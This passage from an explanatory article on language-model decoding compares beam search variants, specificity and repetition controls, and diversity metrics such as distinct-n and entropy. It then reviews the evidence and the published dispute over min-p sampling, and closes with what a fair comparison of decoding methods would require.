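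Methods with similar diversity can still differ in adequacy. Three methods had a distinct-2 of about 0.7, but their adequacy ranged from 52.0% for iterative beam search to 59.9% for a wide beam followed by clustering. The clustering method groups 100 candidates by meaning and takes the most probable ones from the larger groups. Compared with an ordinary beam of 10, it raised distinct-2 from 0.45 to 0.70 and lowered adequacy by only about two percentage points. It needs more computation, and Ippolito and colleagues recommend drawing the 100 candidates by sampling instead of beam search.

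Clustered beam search groups partial replies by meaning during the search. People found its replies about as interesting as sampled ones and judged them adequate much more often. This is a better trade-off than sampling offers, although distinct-2 scores barely reflect it.

Human replies scored higher than every decoding method on both adequacy and interest, although judges found them less fluent than beam search replies. Adequacy and interest therefore need not conflict. The trade-off between them is specific to these chatbots and decoding methods, and a better network could improve both.

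The table doesn't establish which method is best. Ippolito and colleagues ran each beam method with the setting its inventors recommended, and they acknowledge that these choices may explain some of the differences. The Hamming penalty, based on Diverse Beam Search, made the lists less varied than ordinary beam search did, perhaps because its setting came from image captioning. When they named overall winners, they gave diversity half the weight in the ranking, and a different weight could produce different winners.

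### One chatbot with adjustable specificity

*What makes a good conversation?* comes closer to showing how fluency and relevance change as diversity increases. It compared 28 versions of one encoder-decoder chatbot that varied in repetition, specificity, relatedness to the user's message and question-asking. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each version and rated it.

To control specificity during beam search, the researchers added a bonus to each word's log-probability:

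$$\log P(w \mid \text{context}) + k \cdot \text{rarity}(w).$$

Rarity runs from 0 for the word that appears in the most replies to 1 for the rarest words. A weight $k$ of 4 therefore favours the rarest words over the most common word by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. With a weight of 8, the factor is about 3,000. The ratings below run from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 after correcting for harsh and lenient raters.

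| Weight | Average rarity | Makes sense | Fluent | Interesting | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 3.58 | 3.53 | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3.54 | 3.45 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.87 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| Human | 0.21 | 3.68 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.04 |

Engagement peaked at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words were about as rare as those in human replies. The gain over a weight of 0 is too small to be certain, but the sharp drop between 6 and 8 is clear. In one example, a user mentions studying law. The chatbot answers "That sounds like a lot of fun!" at a weight of 0 and adds a question about the user's studies at 3. At 7 it says it majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it mixes words from several languages. Replies became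 nonsense at different weights for different messages, so no fixed weight is safe for all of them. Mutual-information decoding produced ungrammatical replies for a similar reason.

The researchers also tried training the network to control specificity. They sorted the training replies into ten groups by average rarity and labeled each reply with its group, so they could later request a group. This produced a narrower range of specificity but less nonsense. At an average rarity of about 0.25, the trained version scored 3.51 for making sense and 2.79 for interest, while the decoding bonus scored 3.41 and 2.93. Neither difference is larger than the likely error, so the two methods may offer nearly the same trade-off between sense and interest.

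A similar bonus for relatedness, which favoured words close in meaning to the user's last message, was less successful. With no bonus, the chatbot responded to a question about going for coffee by talking about playing the piano. At a weight of 5 it answered "I do, usually at starbucks", and at 11 it listed drinks. But average ratings for making sense fell from 3.70 at a weight of 0 to 3.41 at 5, 3.12 at 10 and 2.63 at 13. The researchers had checked 100 replies themselves and thought the weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers seem to have minded slightly odd replies more than generic ones.

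Reducing repetition, by contrast, improved both fluency and engagement. In the beam-search baseline, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. Controlling repetition cut this to under 1%, while fluency rose from 3.09 to 3.53 and engagement from 2.29 to 2.82. It also suppressed some questions, because "do you" and "what is" are repeated word pairs too. A version trained to ask a question in every reply did so 98% of the time without repetition control and 80% with it.

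### How the question changes the winner

These ratings also show how much an evaluation depends on what researchers ask. Of the specificity weights in the table, a weight of 0 scored highest for making sense and a weight of 4 scored highest for engagement. On the interest scale, weights of 4 and 6 scored almost the same, barely ahead of a weight of 0.

The researchers then showed people the same conversations in pairs and asked which speaker was more interesting. People chose the weight of 6 over the weight of 0 in 84% of comparisons, and the weight of 4 over the weight of 0 in 76%. The rating scale had barely shown this difference, and people were choosing a setting whose replies made less sense.

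Question-asking had a similar pattern. The chatbot version that people rated most engaging asked a question in 66% of its replies, but they rated a version with 49% as the best listener. Even when the chatbot asked a question in nearly every reply, only 12% of people said it asked too many. The 66% version scored 2.99 for engagement, almost matching the 3.04 that people scored. When raters guessed whether they had talked to a bot or a person, however, it scored 2.35 and people scored 3.35.

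In *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (Norlund and Stenbom, 2021), judges saw no sign of machine writing in 68% of the model's replies, but thought that only 48% of the replies added information. A chatbot that gives safe, dull answers can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The early tests of mutual information had the opposite bias, because they told judges to prefer specific replies.

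### Distinct-n and its successors

Some methods also score higher on distinct-n for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a chatbot picks each word at random from 1,000 equally likely words. After $N$ words, the expected number of different words is $1000\,(1 - 0.999^N)$.

| Words produced | Different words expected | distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 |
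| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

The chatbot is the same in every row. If one version writes 100 ten-word replies and another writes 100 twenty-word replies, the second scores 0.43 instead of 0.63 only because its replies are longer. A minimum-length rule could therefore appear to reduce variety when it does not.

Distinct-n also gives gibberish high scores. The replies "I like dogs", "I like cats", "I went home" and "We went home" contain twelve words, seven of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.58. Twelve unrelated dictionary words score 1. In Ippolito and colleagues' test, untruncated sampling had the highest distinct-2 and the lowest fluency and adequacy.

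Comparing the same number of words from each system removes most of the length problem. Another correction divides the number of different words by the number expected in a random draw of the same length. Every row of the table would then score about 1. This is fairer to long replies, but random words would still get a top score.

Ippolito and colleagues also use a measure that takes account of how often each sequence occurs. If $f_w$ is the share of all n-token sequences that are $w$, the measure is

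$$-\sum_w f_w \log f_w.$$

Suppose two chatbots each produce eight words, four of them different. One uses each word twice, and the other uses one word five times and the rest once. Both have a distinct-1 of 0.5, but the entropy is 1.39 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so entropy reflects the overuse of one word. However, entropy tends to rise with length. Eight different words have an entropy of 2.08 and sixteen have 2.77, so entropy favours long output, while distinct-n favours short output.

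Neither measure detects that "I'm not sure" and "I don't know" mean much the same. Measures based on meaning turn each reply into a vector, so that similar replies have similar vectors, and then calculate how widely the vectors spread. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) did this for answers to school mathematics problems. It used the covariance of the vectors, which records how they vary together, to estimate an upper limit on their entropy.

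They included only correct answers, so that a method could not gain diversity by writing nonsense. A chatbot has no answer key, but researchers could include only replies that judges consider sensible. This would still not measure whether people enjoy the replies. Ippolito and colleagues expected interest to rise with diversity, but it did not rise with any of their diversity statistics.

### Min-p sampling

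Nguyen and colleagues devised their diversity measure to test min-p sampling, a recent method that they claim improves both quality and diversity. Its rule is the safeguard from contrastive decoding, used alone. Min-p keeps only tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability:

$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times P_{\max}.$$

In the earlier example about Saturday, min-p with $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$ keeps all five named places, including "museum" at 0.05, and removes the long tail.

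Min-p matters most at high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows needs the word "light", and the model gives that word a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ then keeps many unsuitable words and chooses "light" only 38% of the time. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and chooses "light" 81% of the time.

Min-p does not remove the effect of temperature, though. A temperature of $t$ changes the ratio between two probabilities from $r$ to $r^{1/t}$, so min-p keeps a token if

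$$\frac{P(v)}{P_{\max}} \ge p_{\text{base}}^{\,t}$$

before the temperature change. With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, the limit is a tenth of the top probability at temperature 1 and a thousandth at temperature 3. With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.05$, it is one eight-thousandth at temperature 3. Ding, Li and colleagues, in *Min-k Sampling*, accordingly group min-p with top-k and nucleus sampling as extremely sensitive to temperature.

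Part of the evidence for min-p comes from accuracy on school mathematics problems. With Mistral 7B, an open language model, min-p scored 18.4% at a temperature of 1.5, while nucleus sampling scored 0.7%. Both did far better at low temperatures, where the best score was 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for nucleus sampling. A temperature of 1.5 makes nucleus sampling much more random than min-p, so comparing the methods at the same temperature does not compare them at the same diversity.

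Nguyen and colleagues also compared 20 settings of each method on both accuracy and diversity, and min-p gave the better trade-off between the two. This is the right kind of comparison and the best evidence for their claim, although it covers one model and one type of problem.

### The dispute over min-p

The min-p paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and the organisers chose it for a talk. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, then re-examined its evidence and concluded that min-p did not improve quality, diversity, or the trade-off between them. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the work began with a student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that he could make any sampling method win by choosing which results to show.

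In the original human study, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the first version of the paper left out the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the data, and pooled all the settings into one statistical test. One of those settings was nucleus sampling with $p = 0.1$, which is close to greedy search and scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

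Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the higher-diversity settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Its average was slightly higher in all 12, so the data do not show that the methods are equal. But everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so the small leads may reflect those particular stories, and more raters would not have ruled that out.

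They also tested the samplers on the mathematics problems, using about 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. When they gave each sampler the same number of settings to try, the best scores were nearly identical. With a corrected prompt format, min-p was ahead for 2 of 12 models. These results undermine the claim of higher accuracy but are weak evidence about diversity. The best scores were likely to be similar anyway, because the settings included a temperature of 0, at which all the samplers are the same, and accuracy tends to be highest at low temperatures.

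The evidence from automated judging had a similar weakness. A language model compared stories generated at many settings with ordinary samples at temperature 1, and min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as nucleus sampling. Min-p's best win rate was 56.5%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The same setting with a different random seed won 52.9% of comparisons, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

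In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second human study. In the new study, they applied temperature before truncation, used longer stories, and told raters to penalise incoherence. Each cell below gives the quality score, then the diversity score, both out of 10.

| Temperature | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 | Min-p, 0.05 |
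|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67; 6.23 | 7.20; 6.53 | 7.57; 6.97 | 7.33; 6.63 |
| 2 | 7.37; 6.97 | 1.37; 1.37 | 7.50; 7.10 | 6.03; 7.80 |
| 3 | 1.23; 1.27 | 1.03; 1.07 | 5.80; 5.90 | 1.27; 1.30 |

Min-p clearly tolerates high temperatures better, but at its best settings it is only slightly ahead of nucleus sampling at a temperature of 2, and of ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, which scored 7.43 and 6.70. These leads are within the margin of error. The one exceptionally high diversity score, 7.80, is disputed because Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data. Raters also saw only one story per setting, so their diversity scores cannot measure how much a sampler's stories differ from one another.

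The second study is another example of how instructions and materials affect results. Ordinary sampling at temperature 2 scored about 7.8 for quality in the first study but close to 1 in the second. Ordinary sampling does not truncate, so the order of temperature and truncation should not affect it. The drop must have come from something else, such as the new instructions, the longer stories or another difference in the software.

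Min-p makes a badly chosen temperature less harmful, which helps people who experiment with high temperatures. The human studies do not show that it produces better stories than an older method with a well-chosen setting.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A fair test would give every method the same number of settings, from nearly greedy to nearly untruncated. Researchers would choose among the settings using one set of messages and report results on another, so that a lucky run could not decide the winner. They would compare quality at equal diversity across the whole range. If the curves crossed, each method would be best over some range of $\lambda$, and there would be no single winner.

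A test of chatbot decoding methods should compare sampling with beam search that uses mutual-information reranking or clustering, and run every method on the same network. Repetition rules and average reply length should also match, since either can change ratings more than the decoding method does. The diversity measure should count differences in meaning among sensible replies, both to one message and across many conversations.

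Researchers should fix the wording of their questions in advance and ask people to judge sense, relevance and interest separately, then choose between whole conversations. Each setting would need many independently generated conversations, because ratings from fifty people who read the same three stories can measure the quality of those stories precisely but reveal little about the method that produced them.
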